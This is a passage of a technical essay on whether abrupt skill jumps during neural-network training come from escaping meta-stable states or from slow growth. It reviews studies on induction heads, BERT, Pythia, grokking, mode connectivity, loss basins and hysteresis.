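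Slow growth explains the regular timing more easily. The induction head is useless until a previous-token head has marked the tokens, and the marks are less useful until something reads them. In the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, a similar dependence between two layers produces a plateau and then a fast rise, without a barrier. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a minimal task with a modified transformer and proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the weights. In their experiments, only three of these dimensions accounted for the emergence of the induction head, and the time it took to emerge grew with the square of the context length. This power law fits slow growth well, although a barrier that rose with the logarithm of the length would also produce one.

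Simpler strategies may also hold the circuit back. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, transformers were trained on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before it, with new probabilities for every sequence. They first gave all tokens equal probability, then predicted from how often each token had appeared, and finally switched quickly to predicting from which tokens tended to follow which. The paper found evidence that the simpler solutions delayed the best one. They may have trapped the model behind a barrier, but they could also have slowed training without one, because a partial solution removes some of the error that would otherwise push the weights towards a better solution.

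### Attention to grammar before grammatical skill

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found two jumps in a row in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. They trained it on books and Wikipedia with three random seeds.

Their internal measure compared the model's attention with the grammar of each sentence. In "ugly nests", for example, "ugly" depends on "nests". They chose the attention heads that best followed each kind of grammatical link and counted how often those heads pointed to the right word. Their outside test was BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs, one grammatical and one not. A model passes a pair if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

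They dated each jump by the point where a curve bends upwards most:

$$\text{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t\;[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)] - [f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]$$

This method is useful for putting jumps in order, but it finds a "break" in any curve, even a smooth one, so only the curve itself can show whether a change was sudden. BERT's curves do show sudden changes. In every run, the model's attention to grammatical links rose sharply at about the same time, just as the loss began to drop steeply. That drop lasted 20,000 to 30,000 steps, and grammatical skill improved later in it. Both jumps remained when Chen and colleagues used continuous scores.

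They then added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention to grammatical neighbours during training. After 100,000 steps, the models scored as follows (GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks on which they fine-tuned each model):

| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss on missing words | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
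| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The penalised models never showed the usual jump in grammar, which is good evidence that this attention pattern matters for grammatical ability. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary, but that is too strong. The penalised models still scored 67%, well above chance, and the gap to normal models is only about two standard errors. Chen and colleagues themselves say that the model eventually learns other ways to represent some of what it lost.

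Chen and colleagues' most interesting result for the basin reading came from lifting the penalty partway through training. Under the penalty, the models learned a different strategy after about 6,000 steps. If they lifted the penalty well before then, the grammatical attention pattern still appeared, and after a short penalty it appeared earlier than usual. If they waited until the models had learned the other strategy, the usual spike never came and the models ended up with a higher loss than normal ones. Lifting the penalty in the middle of the change produced the worst models.

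Once the penalty was gone, these models trained on the same loss as normal ones, so the difference must come from their history. A worse state that lasts because of how the model got there is a good candidate for a meta-stable state. But three seeds over 100,000 steps can't distinguish a trap from a very slow recovery. The longer the penalty lasted, the later and smaller the spike became, until it disappeared, which would fit a recovery too slow to see.

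The same study shows why examining a single finished model can be misleading. Across seeds, the strength of the attention pattern did not correlate with ability, even though changing the pattern during training clearly affected the outcome.

### Ten Pythia runs at each size

Baherwani and colleagues looked for when individual skills appear in the repeated Pythia runs, ten at each of five model sizes. Their main test was a single prompt containing a string of numbers, followed by the same string without its last number, which the model has to supply. They counted a model as having the skill when it gave the correct token the highest probability.

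They searched each run's 154 checkpoints by starting in the middle and repeatedly halving the remaining range, which takes about eight tests per run. This works only if a model doesn't lose the answer once it has learned it, and they report that no such reversal occurred. The absence of reversals doesn't show whether the earlier state was meta-stable, because a run that has left a saddle doesn't go back, and one that has crossed a barrier into a much deeper basin almost never does.

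The skill appeared at very different times in different runs, but earlier on average in larger models. This helps to explain why larger models succeed more often when training ends at a fixed step, because fewer of their runs end before the skill appears.

Checking whether the model's most likely token is correct gives an all-or-nothing score, but the probability of the correct token jumped too. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a companion post from the same team, reports that in one 410M model this probability stays near zero for most of training and then reaches about 0.6 within a very short interval. The scoring rule therefore did not create the jump. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps (two billion tokens) apart, so the change may have taken anywhere from a few steps to the full 1,000.

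To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that solved the prompt with the one just before it. One head at a time, they copied the attention pattern from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, without changing any weights. They then ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 top-ranked heads together closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints. Two of these heads had learned patterns that make sense for the task, one attending to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied.

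So the earlier checkpoint could already do nearly everything the task required except attend to the right places. Patching the same attention patterns into much older checkpoints would show when the rest of the model became able to turn them into the right answer.

Baherwani and colleagues left out heads that had simply begun to send more attention to the first token, a common pattern that seems to have little to do with the task. The chance overlap they report for the 410M models suggests that this left between 120 and 270 heads. They picked the 16 that helped most on one prompt and then measured the benefit on that same prompt, which may make the recovery look more complete than it would on a new one.

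The researchers checked whether different prompts for the copying task rely on the same heads. For two prompts, they listed the top 16 heads for each and divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. This ratio averaged 0.23 across seven 410M runs, compared with about 0.05 for randomly chosen heads. One run scored 0.46 and another 0.07, barely more than chance. The skill also appeared at different times for different prompts. "Copying" may therefore be a family of related abilities, and a score averaged over many prompts would rise more gradually than the probability on any one of them.

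The pattern was similar for three other tasks: completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence received something. In the last task, one head had been attending mostly to the wrong name, and the jump came when most of its attention moved to the right one. All these tasks are simple, and the largest model has 410 million weights, so the pattern may not hold for harder skills in larger models.

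### Giving a network the right attention pattern

Natural text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on two artificial tasks with known solutions. In the first, the input is a row of 16 random bits. Each of the 16 output bits depends on three input bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A fixed table $A$ lists the three input bits for each output.

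The overall loss stayed flat for long stretches between abrupt drops. Each drop came from the loss on a single output bit. In one example, two heads whose attention had been nearly uniform came to focus on the right input bits between training steps 2,500 and 3,000, and the loss for that output bit fell to zero.

Baherwani and colleagues then showed the network which bits were relevant by adding $c \cdot A$ to its attention scores, where $c$ is a constant. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, adding $c$ to a bit's score multiplies its weight by $e^c$ before normalization. If a head starts with equal attention on all 16 bits, the three relevant ones receive 19% in total. Adding $c = 3$ to their scores raises this to 82%. With this help, the plateaus disappeared and the network learned almost immediately. When each output depended on eight bits, a network without help made almost no progress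 in 10,000 steps, while one with help finished in fewer than 1,000.

The second task used cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which each new cell depends on three neighbours in the previous row. Longer rows made the plateau much longer, although the rule was no harder. With 512 cells per row, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When it received the right pattern, the plateau lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length.

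These results show that the delay comes from finding the right attention pattern. They don't show whether the network was stuck, like a marble behind a hump, or moving very slowly, like a marble on a gentle slope, because giving it the pattern would help in either case.

The companion post describes the plateau as a search through possible patterns. With 16 input bits, there are 560 ways to choose three and 12,870 ways to choose eight, and the task was indeed hardest when about half the bits mattered. But the number of patterns can't be the whole explanation. There are only 496 ways to choose two bits out of 32, yet networks almost always failed on 32-bit rows unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them.

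Adding attention heads helped on both tasks, which Baherwani and colleagues take as a sign that heads search in parallel. Changing the architecture had a larger effect. MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with a learned, fixed mixing of positions, learned the first task about ten times as fast as a transformer but did worse on the second.

A model's starting weights can also make the jump happen sooner. In a preliminary test with four seeds, Baherwani and colleagues briefly trained 160M-parameter models on artificial sequences before training them on ordinary text. These models tended to learn to complete a repeated word sooner, even counting the extra training, but they did not consistently learn to continue numbered lists sooner.

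### Grokking

In grokking, the delay is long enough to study in detail. Power and colleagues reported the effect in 2022 in small networks that learned modular arithmetic. The networks began to solve unseen problems without any change in the training procedure.

Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what such a network had learned. To add $a$ and $b$ and wrap round at $p$, it represents the numbers as positions on waves and scores each possible answer $c$ roughly as

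$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{p}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

Every wave reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. With $p = 113$, the slowest wave ($k=1$) is still 0.998 at the neighboring answer, so it barely separates the two. The wave with $k=40$ is −0.61 there, so a few waves together clearly distinguish the right answer.

Once researchers know which waves the finished network uses, they can return to earlier checkpoints and measure how well the network would do with those waves alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* summarises Nanda and colleagues' finding that the general solution grew steadily through the plateau, while memorised answers still dominated the output. Test accuracy rose sharply when the general solution was complete and the network discarded the memorised one.

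This is strong evidence against the idea that the network stays in a basin until a chance perturbation moves it out. The regular timing of the jumps in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* is also evidence against this. But these results don't show that all grokking works the same way. For example, there was a local minimum in the three-layer linear network that Ersoy and Wiesner started from an earlier solution.

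Varma and colleagues explained in 2023 why a network leaves the memorised solution. Weight decay favours whichever solution gets the same results with smaller weights. Memorising requires larger weights with every extra example, while a general rule needs about the same weights however many examples there are. Suppose that each memorised example adds 0.01 to the weight penalty and the rule adds 20 in total. The two penalties are equal at 2,000 examples, which is the critical dataset size in this made-up case. Weight decay favours memorising below that size and the rule above it.

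Varma and colleagues confirmed two predictions of this theory. A network that has grokked should lose the skill if it continues training on a dataset well below the critical size, which they called "ungrokking". Close to the critical size, a network may only partly generalise, which they called "semi-grokking". A network that memorises is already in its best state if the dataset is below the critical size. Above that size, it meets half of the definition of meta-stability, because a better state exists. The other half is that leaving the current state takes a rare push, and the steady hidden progress suggests that the network didn't need one.

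Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel proposed a theory of grokking as a first-order transition. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, they studied two-layer networks and derived an effective energy with one minimum for memorising and another for generalising. The generalising minimum becomes the lower one as training time or regularisation increases. A change in regularisation can make a different solution best. Time is harder to understand as a control parameter, because if the data and settings stay the same, so does the energy, and more time only gives the network a better chance of reaching a minimum that was already lower. Such a theory can show that two competing solutions exist, as Lavie and colleagues did for their copy head, but it explains little about how a network gets from one to the other.

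Grokking is also quite different from ordinary language model training. It usually involves a small, closed problem and many passes through the same examples, and it usually depends heavily on weight decay. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that nobody has shown that its numerical results carry over to large-scale pretraining.

### Looking for stages without knowing the circuit

The measures for induction heads and grokking depend on knowing what the finished circuit looks like. Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used a more general measure, the local learning coefficient. It is a local version of $\lambda$, the complexity term in the free energy of singular learning theory, and it is lower where more nearby weight settings work almost equally well.

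They estimated this number for transformer checkpoints by randomly sampling weights around each one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the curve changed direction at the same points as known events in the models' development, such as the formation of new structures. Chen and colleagues saw a related effect in BERT with a different measure, the number of dimensions that the model's representations effectively fill. This measure fell for most of training but rose abruptly between the jump in attention and the jump in grammar.

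A change in complexity is a good sign that training has entered a new stage, but it can't show whether the model had to cross a barrier to get there. Also, the coefficient is defined for a minimum, and a model in the middle of training may not be at one.

The November 2025 study *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* makes a stronger claim with weaker evidence. Noah Hong and Tao Hong trained a model with 3.6 million weights on Shakespeare, one character at a time, with five seeds. Around epochs 230 to 250, the average length of the correctly spelled words it wrote began to rise from about 1.5 characters to 2.5. The number of different misspelled words peaked and then fell. The overall loss showed no sign of a transition.

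To compute their main order parameter, they divide the generated text into groups of 21 words, count the correct words in each, and divide the variance of these counts by the mean. They expect a value of 1 from random, independent events, and lower values suggest regularity. They do the same for incorrect words. Early in training, the value is near 1 for correct words and low for incorrect ones. Later this reverses, which they interpret as a reorganisation of the model.

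Much of this reversal would occur even if every word were correct or incorrect by chance, independently of the others. If a share $p$ of the words is correct, the number of correct words in a group has mean $21p$ and variance $21p(1-p)$. The measure is then $1-p$ for correct words and $p$ for incorrect ones:

| Share of correct words | Measure for correct words | Measure for incorrect words |
|---|---|---|
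| 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |

A steady improvement in spelling is enough to reverse the two values. It would not explain the brief return towards 1 that Hong and Hong report for correct words during the transition, but the evidence for that return is limited to five seeds and one tiny dataset.

They also argue that the temporary rise in misspellings shows the model crossing a barrier, but a barrier is a rise in loss, and their loss curves were smooth. A simpler explanation for the peak is that a model that writes single characters can make only a few different mistakes, while one that has just started to write three-letter words can make thousands. They acknowledge that they tested only one model size and one text, and have not linked their statistics to changes inside the network.

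### Stuck or slowly getting there

The most useful evidence comes from before the jump. On the tilted track, the marble stays close to the bottom of its well until it crosses, so a record from halfway through the wait looks just like one from the beginning. In the saddle example, a skill that starts at 0.000001 has grown a thousandfold by the halfway point, but only to 0.001, which is too small to see on an ordinary plot.

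A researcher therefore has to plot the internal measure for individual runs, on a logarithmic scale if it starts close to zero. Averages over seeds don't help, because if ten runs jump at different times, their average climbs gradually even if no run made any progress before its jump.

Grokking passes this test for slow growth, at least in the arithmetic networks that Nanda and colleagues examined. The Pythia results are less clear. The patching experiment shows that most of the copying machinery was in place at the last checkpoint before the jump, but not whether the missing attention patterns had been growing for a long time or formed within a few hundred steps. Attention looks roughly uniform before the jump in Baherwani and colleagues' figures, which could mean either that the patterns were not yet growing or that they were still too weak to see.

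Calling the plateau a search doesn't settle the question either. If each head tried patterns at random and had the same small chance of success at every step, the wait would be memoryless, as in an escape over a barrier. A model with four times as many heads would succeed four times as fast on average, so the earlier onset in larger models would fit too. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* rejects the idea that success is a matter of chance at each step and attributes the differences in onset time to the starting weights. This is plausible, but the onset times alone don't prove it.

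A narrow spread of onset times would still be strong evidence against memoryless escape from the start of training. If ten runs of the same model size had memoryless waits, the slowest would take more than ten times as long as the fastest in 92% of cases. If the waits had a standard deviation of 18% of their mean, the slowest would typically take less than twice as long as the fastest. The ten Pythia seeds at each size are enough for this rough comparison, as long as runs that never succeed count as waits of more than 143,000 steps. A wide spread would be harder to interpret, since each seed might have its own fixed schedule.

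To separate these possibilities, a researcher could make 20 copies of a checkpoint from shortly before a jump and continue training each on the data in a different order. If the weights already determine when the skill will appear, the copies should jump at nearly the same time. If the jump depends on a rare fluctuation, the jump times should be as spread out as exponentially distributed waiting times. Pythia's public checkpoints make this experiment feasible for the copying skill, and at these model sizes it would take far less compute than pretraining 20 models.

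The same experiment would be most interesting for BERT, where a model's history kept it in a worse state. One could take a model that had settled on the other strategy, remove the penalty, and train 20 copies for much longer than 100,000 steps. If the attention pattern returned in all the copies at about the same time, the model was only slow to recover. If it returned in a few copies at widely scattered times, that would be the best evidence so far of a language model escaping a meta-stable state.

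## Testing for a barrier between the two states

Suppose a researcher makes copies of a checkpoint from shortly before a jump, trains each copy on the data in a different order, and stops when half of the copies have the skill. If the failed copies are in a meta-stable state, the loss must rise before it falls along every path through weight space from a failed copy to a successful one. Nobody can check every path, but a researcher can easily measure the loss along the straight line between two models.

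### Averaging two models in steps

Let $\theta_A$ be the weights of the failed copy and $\theta_B$ those of the successful one. A point on the line between them is

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\theta_B$$

Each such point is a complete model, in which every weight is an average of the two corresponding weights. The researcher sets $\alpha$ to 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and measures the loss of all 11 models on the same text, which requires no training. A bump in the resulting curve means the line passes through a region of higher loss.

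A test of meta-stability should measure the height of the bump from the failed copy's loss. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) instead subtract the average error of the two end points from the highest error on the line. This works well when the two models are equally good, but a model that lacks a skill should have a higher loss than one that has it. Suppose the failed copy has a loss of 2.00, the successful one 1.80, and the highest point between them 2.05. Their formula gives a height of 0.15, although the loss rises only 0.05 above the failed copy's. With noise of strength 0.01, using 0.15 instead of 0.05 changes the exponential factor in the marble's waiting time from about 150 to over 3 million. The formula would give 0.10 even if the loss never rose above the failed copy's 2.00.

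The loss measured along the path between the two models should be the one that training minimises, including any penalty on large weights. A drop in a benchmark score along the path doesn't impede training, because training doesn't optimise that score. The rise in loss may also be tiny. If a skill affects one token in 10,000 and the loss on those tokens rises by 1 along the path, the average loss rises by only 0.0001. To detect such a small rise, the researcher needs to compare the models on the same tokens and also plot the loss on the skill separately.

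Training noise can also hide a small barrier. It keeps the weights above the bottom of their loss valley, and averaging two noisy models can bring the weights closer to the bottom. Briefly training both copies with a much smaller step size before averaging lets them settle, which reduces this problem.

A training run that goes through a jump is a path between the two states. If the researcher measures the loss on a large fixed sample at every step, the highest value along that path sets an upper limit on the barrier. In the models that formed induction heads, the overall loss kept falling throughout, so any barrier must have been too small to distinguish from noise.

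### Two ways to find a barrier that isn't there

The order of the hidden units in a layer is arbitrary, so two networks can compute the same function with different weights. For example, a network with two hidden units might output $\max(0, w_1x) + \max(0, w_2x)$. It returns $|x|$ with weights $(1,-1)$ and also with weights $(-1,1)$, which only swap the two units. Halfway between these settings, both weights are zero and the network returns zero for every input. A straight line between the two settings therefore crosses a large barrier, even though both compute the same function.

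A layer with 100 hidden units has about $9\times10^{157}$ possible orders, so two networks that start from different random weights will almost never have matching units in the same order. Researchers usually reorder one network's units to best match the other's before averaging. Reordering alone may not remove every false barrier in a transformer, because each attention head compares two lists of numbers, a query and a key, and rotating both in the same way leaves the result unchanged. Copies of one checkpoint are much safer to compare, because their units start out matched.

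The straight line may also cross a hill that another path goes around. Suppose the loss at $(x,y)$ is $(x^2+y^2-1)^2$. The points $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$ both have zero loss, and the line between them passes through the origin, where the loss is 1. But every point on the circle of radius 1 centered at the origin has zero loss, so the two points belong to one connected valley.

To look for such a detour, the researcher bends the line and trains the position of the bend to lower the loss along both legs. In this example, a single bend at $(0, 1.2)$ lowers the route's highest loss from 1 to 0.19, and more bends would bring it close to zero. Draxler, Garipov and others found curved paths of constant loss or error between image classifiers trained from different random weights. Frankle and colleagues cite this work and expect such paths to connect all the networks in their own study.

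The test can therefore rule out a barrier but can't confirm one. If the loss never rises along a path from the failed copy to the successful one, there is no barrier between them. If it rises along the straight line, that rise is only an upper limit on the barrier's height, and a better path may lower the limit to zero. Even when there is no barrier, a path without a rise may be hard to find, because where the loss is flat there is no gradient to follow, and a model might drift for a long time before reaching a region where the loss falls.

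### When copies of one network stay connected

Frankle and colleagues used interpolation to find out how early the outcome of training is settled. They trained an image classifier for $k$ steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different image order and different random distortions. They measured the error at 30 points between the two finished copies, and counted a rise of less than two percentage points as no barrier. For each $k$, they averaged nine comparisons, three for each of three sets of starting weights.

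When the copies separated at the very start, the error between them usually rose to the level of random guessing, although they had begun with identical weights. The exception was LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits. When they separated later, the barrier shrank and then disappeared:

| Network | Images | Share of training after which copies stay connected |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 0% |
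| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, small photographs | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10, small photographs | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet, a large photograph collection | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, a large photograph collection | 20% |

Copies that separate late also have less time to drift apart, which alone could explain the trend. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained the late copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks for a full run, with the step size reset to its starting value. The barriers were practically the same. The table shows test error. On the training images, ResNet-50 settled later, and Inception-v3 did not settle at any of the points they tried.

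The design has become a standard tool, and *Model Merging* (2026), an overview of methods for combining trained networks, still presents the loss barrier as its key measure. But all these networks classify images. For a language model, the useful copies to compare would be those made after this early period but before a jump. If one copy gained the skill and another did not, and the loss fell all the way along the line from the copy without the skill to the copy with it, then the state without the skill could not be meta-stable.

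### BERT models that learned different rules

Copies of a language model do not always stay connected when researchers fine-tune them (train them further on a narrower task). In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the data and the random starting weights of a new output layer.

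Nearly all the copies did equally well on ordinary test sentences. To tell them apart, Juneja and colleagues used HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which simple shortcuts give the wrong answer. "The dog scared the cat" does not imply "The dog was scared by the cat", but a model that only checks whether the same words appear will predict that it does.

They first took the five copies that did best on these pairs and the five that did worst. Copies within each group were well connected, but the loss rose on lines between the two groups. For all 100 copies they used a stricter measure, the convexity gap, which is the height of the largest bump on any part of the line. If the loss at five equally spaced points is 0.50, 0.40, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.50, the usual barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds its value at the ends, but the convexity gap is 0.05 because the middle point is 0.05 above its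 two neighbours.

Juneja and colleagues grouped the copies by this gap, without using their answers on HANS, and got a larger cluster and a smaller one with 12 copies. They repeated the analysis with 100 copies fine-tuned on QQP, in which the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The difficult pairs for this task, called PAWS, contain the same words in a different order.

| Average score | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
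|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary sentences (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS, misleading word overlap (accuracy) | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, ordinary questions (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| PAWS, reordered words (F1) | 0.436 | 0.424 |

The difference on HANS is large, although even the better cluster is wrong more often than right. Juneja and colleagues conclude that copies in the larger cluster use sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words. The QQP clusters differ much less on their difficult pairs. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, one copy out of 48 accounted for all the large gaps, and it judged unfamiliar kinds of sentence better than the rest did.

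Geometry alone could sort the copies by how they generalise. This helps interpret two clusters of test scores, because here two kinds of behaviour correspond to two regions of weights. The barrier also seems unlikely to be an artefact of how the hidden units are ordered, since Juneja and colleagues looked for a reordering that would match the copies better and found none.

Their further claim, that the clusters are separate local minima that trap training, is doubtful. They saw QQP copies in the middle of a cluster move further into it during fine-tuning, while some near the edge drifted from the smaller cluster to the larger. But fine-tuning lasted only three passes through the data, and the standard BERT script shrinks the step size to zero by the end, so almost any model would stay where it was.

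An appendix contains stronger evidence against trapping. Juneja and colleagues easily found a curved path between a copy that relied on shortcuts and one that generalised better, and the loss on ordinary sentences stayed nearly constant along it. A barrier is defined as the rise in loss along the easiest path, so there is practically none between these two copies. Performance on HANS did get worse along this path, which shows that a skill can vary a lot even where the loss on the training task barely changes. A copy may stay in the smaller cluster simply because the two rules are almost equally good for the task, which leaves little slope in the loss from one to the other.

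The clusters also depend on how the models were prepared. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained longer, and its fine-tuned copies had bumps of similar size but no clear clusters. The clusters in BERT largely disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained the new output layer first and then the whole model. So changing how fine-tuning starts may be enough to send nearly every copy to the same region.

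### Flat ground around a finished model

Work on larger language models more often uses "basin" in its other sense, a region of weights with nearly equal performance. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025; not the team that studied grammatical attention in BERT) looked for such regions by adding noise to the weights of finished models. For each weight, they drew a random number from a bell curve, multiplied it by a common scale $\alpha$ and added the result to the weight. They then ran four benchmarks, which measured general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests.

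For Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, refusals did not change at all up to a scale of 0.001, nor did mathematics and general knowledge up to 0.0015. The coding score behaved like this:

| Scale of the noise | Coding score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 0.89 |
| 0.002 | 0.86 |
| 0.003 | 0.80 |
| 0.004 | 0.74 |
| 0.005 | 0.45 |
| 0.006 | 0 |

The flat region was wider in larger models. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion weights, had almost no flat region, and the 32-billion-weight model tolerated nearly twice as much noise per weight as the 7-billion-weight model. Chen and colleagues also saw the region widen gradually during the pretraining of a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights.

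Chen and colleagues describe a broad "basic capability basin" from pretraining, with narrower basins for mathematics, coding and safety that later training forms near it. But in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the safety basin was about as wide as the basic one, while the coding basin was narrower. In a Mistral model, the safety basin was much narrower than the basic one. They measured the basins' widths but inferred the order in which the basins formed. Apart from a small GPT-2 model, they tested only models that already had chat or instruction training, because base models could not answer the benchmarks. Comparing models before and after each training stage would show whether that stage formed its own basin.

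The landscape's flat floor and steep walls also depend heavily on the scoring method. When Chen and colleagues used likelihoods instead of counting right and wrong answers, the landscape was smooth. They argue that a scoring threshold doesn't fully explain the shape, because the noisy models often phrased their solutions differently and still reached the right answer. This is good evidence that the skill is robust, but a score based only on the final answer would still hide a gradual loss of confidence.

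Widths are hard to compare across models because the same noise matters less to a model with larger weights. In networks that rescale their signals between layers, one can often double certain weights without changing any output, and the model then tolerates twice as much noise in them. Noise of 0.010 raised the small GPT-2 model's loss only from 3.05 to 3.13, whereas Qwen2.5-7B could no longer write working code at 0.006. These results don't show that the GPT-2 model is more robust, because the two models' weights may differ in scale and because loss and coding ability are different measures. Comparisons within one model family are safer, but they can still be distorted by differences in weight scale.

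Random noise also misses the directions that matter most. Chen and colleagues searched for the worst direction by adjusting the weights to raise the loss, and found that even the smallest step they tested destroyed every capability. Both results can hold because there are so many directions. Noise with a scale of 0.003 moves a model with 7 billion weights a total distance of about 251, but only about 0.003 along any one direction chosen in advance.

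Fine-tuning does not move a model in a random direction, so the distance it moves is a poor guide to whether it leaves a region. One pass through Alpaca, a set of general instructions, moved the 7-billion-parameter model by at most 3.14. Ten steps on harmful examples moved it by only 0.071, but in a direction along which its refusals quickly collapsed while its other skills survived.

None of this shows that training crossed a barrier to reach the flat region, because a system returns to most attractors after a small disturbance, however it first reached them. In the earlier saddle example, the finished skill is also stable, yet the system reached it without crossing a barrier.

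The training method can even change the region's width without changing the route to it. Chen and colleagues trained a second GPT-2 model with random noise added to its weights at every step. Its final loss was 3.11, close to the ordinary model's 3.05. But adding noise of 0.035 to the trained weights raised its loss only to 3.52, compared with 7.41 for the ordinary model.

A flat region around a model also doesn't show that the model is stuck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that pretrained models are probably not at a true minimum, so some directions still lead downhill, and random noise will almost never find them. A checkpoint that lacks a skill could be in a wide flat region and still have an exit that training is slowly approaching. To learn about a jump from a model's surroundings, one would have to examine the checkpoint before the jump and deliberately search for the exit.

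### Raising the mixing ratio and lowering it again

A hysteresis test checks for a barrier without requiring a search for the easiest path between the two states. The researcher raises and then lowers a control parameter during one long run, and checks whether the skill appears and disappears at the same value. If a barrier separates the states, the two values should differ.

Biographies mixed into web text are a good setting, because Gu and colleagues have already measured the mixing ratios at which new models learn them. To look for a hysteresis loop, one could train a 70M model at a ratio of 0.10, raise the ratio in small steps to 0.50, and then lower it by the same steps. One would record recall and the loss on the biographies at each step. The learning rate has to stay constant, because if it became tiny, the model would keep whatever it had learned at any ratio, and this would look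 like hysteresis.

A researcher can run such a loop by varying the amount of data, though not model size, adding training examples until a skill appears and then removing them. The result depends on whether the removed examples are the ones the model learned from.

A gap between the two thresholds could also come from slow learning and forgetting, so the sweep has to run at several speeds. The table compares the tilted track at a noise of 0.025 with two kinds of delay that involve no barrier. Each figure for the track is twice the tilt at which half the marbles cross during a single hold, ignoring earlier crossings. Both delays start from the same gap at the fastest speed.

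| Time held at each value | Barrier (tilted track) | Delay of fixed length | Delay that grows near the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

With a fixed delay, the gap shrinks in proportion to the speed of the sweep. The last column is for a skill whose growth rate is proportional to its distance from the threshold, like the rare feature that displaced a common one in the linear network of Huang and colleagues. Because the total growth needed is fixed, the overshoot is proportional to the square root of the speed. With a barrier, each tenfold slowdown reduces the gap by roughly the same amount until it closes.

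With only two speeds, measured thresholds would be too uncertain to distinguish the first of these patterns from the last. A clearer test is to hold the ratio fixed between the two thresholds. Suppose the skill appears at 0.35 when the ratio is rising and disappears at 0.20 when it is falling. The researcher could take one model from each branch at 0.27 and train both at that ratio for a long time. If they gradually become alike, as capacity allocation predicts, the gap between the thresholds was caused by a delay. If they stay apart, or if individual runs switch suddenly at widely scattered times, two states probably exist. Smaller batches, which add noise, should make such switches more frequent.

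### Loops in an energy-based model

In *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models*, Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues (2024) measured clear hysteresis loops in restricted Boltzmann machines, a kind of neural network, but not by changing how the machines were trained. A restricted Boltzmann machine has one layer of on-off units that represent data, such as the pixels of an image, and a second layer of hidden units. Its weights give every combination of unit states an energy $E$, and it generates combinations with probability proportional to $e^{-E}$.

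During training, the machine learns the main patterns in the data one after another. Let $w$ be the strength of the first pattern in the weights. While $w$ is small, the generated images form one cloud. When $w$ reaches about 4, the cloud splits in two, one part resembling the pattern and the other its opposite. The distance between the two parts grows continuously from zero, so the transition is second-order. Bachtis and colleagues confirmed the prediction with handwritten digits, photographs of faces and human genetic data. They trained on each dataset at several resolutions and found that the transition became sharper as the number of units grew.

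For the loops, they used machines from three points in training, when $w$ was 4, 4.4 and 5, and kept the weights fixed. They added an external field that favoured the learned pattern and slowly raised it, lowered it past zero to the opposite value, and brought it back. They started each step from the images generated at the previous one. After the transition, the images stayed on one side until the field was strong enough to flip them, and they flipped back at a different field value.

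An equation for a simple magnet, to which Bachtis and colleagues relate the first transition, shows why. If $m$ is the average agreement between an image and the pattern, and $h$ is the field, then

$$m = \tanh\!\left[\frac{w^2}{16}\,(m+h)\right]$$

At $w=4$, each field has only one solution, so there is no loop. There are two stable solutions for fields between about −0.05 and 0.05 at $w=4.4$, and for fields between about −0.16 and 0.16 at $w=5$. The flips happen near the ends of these ranges.

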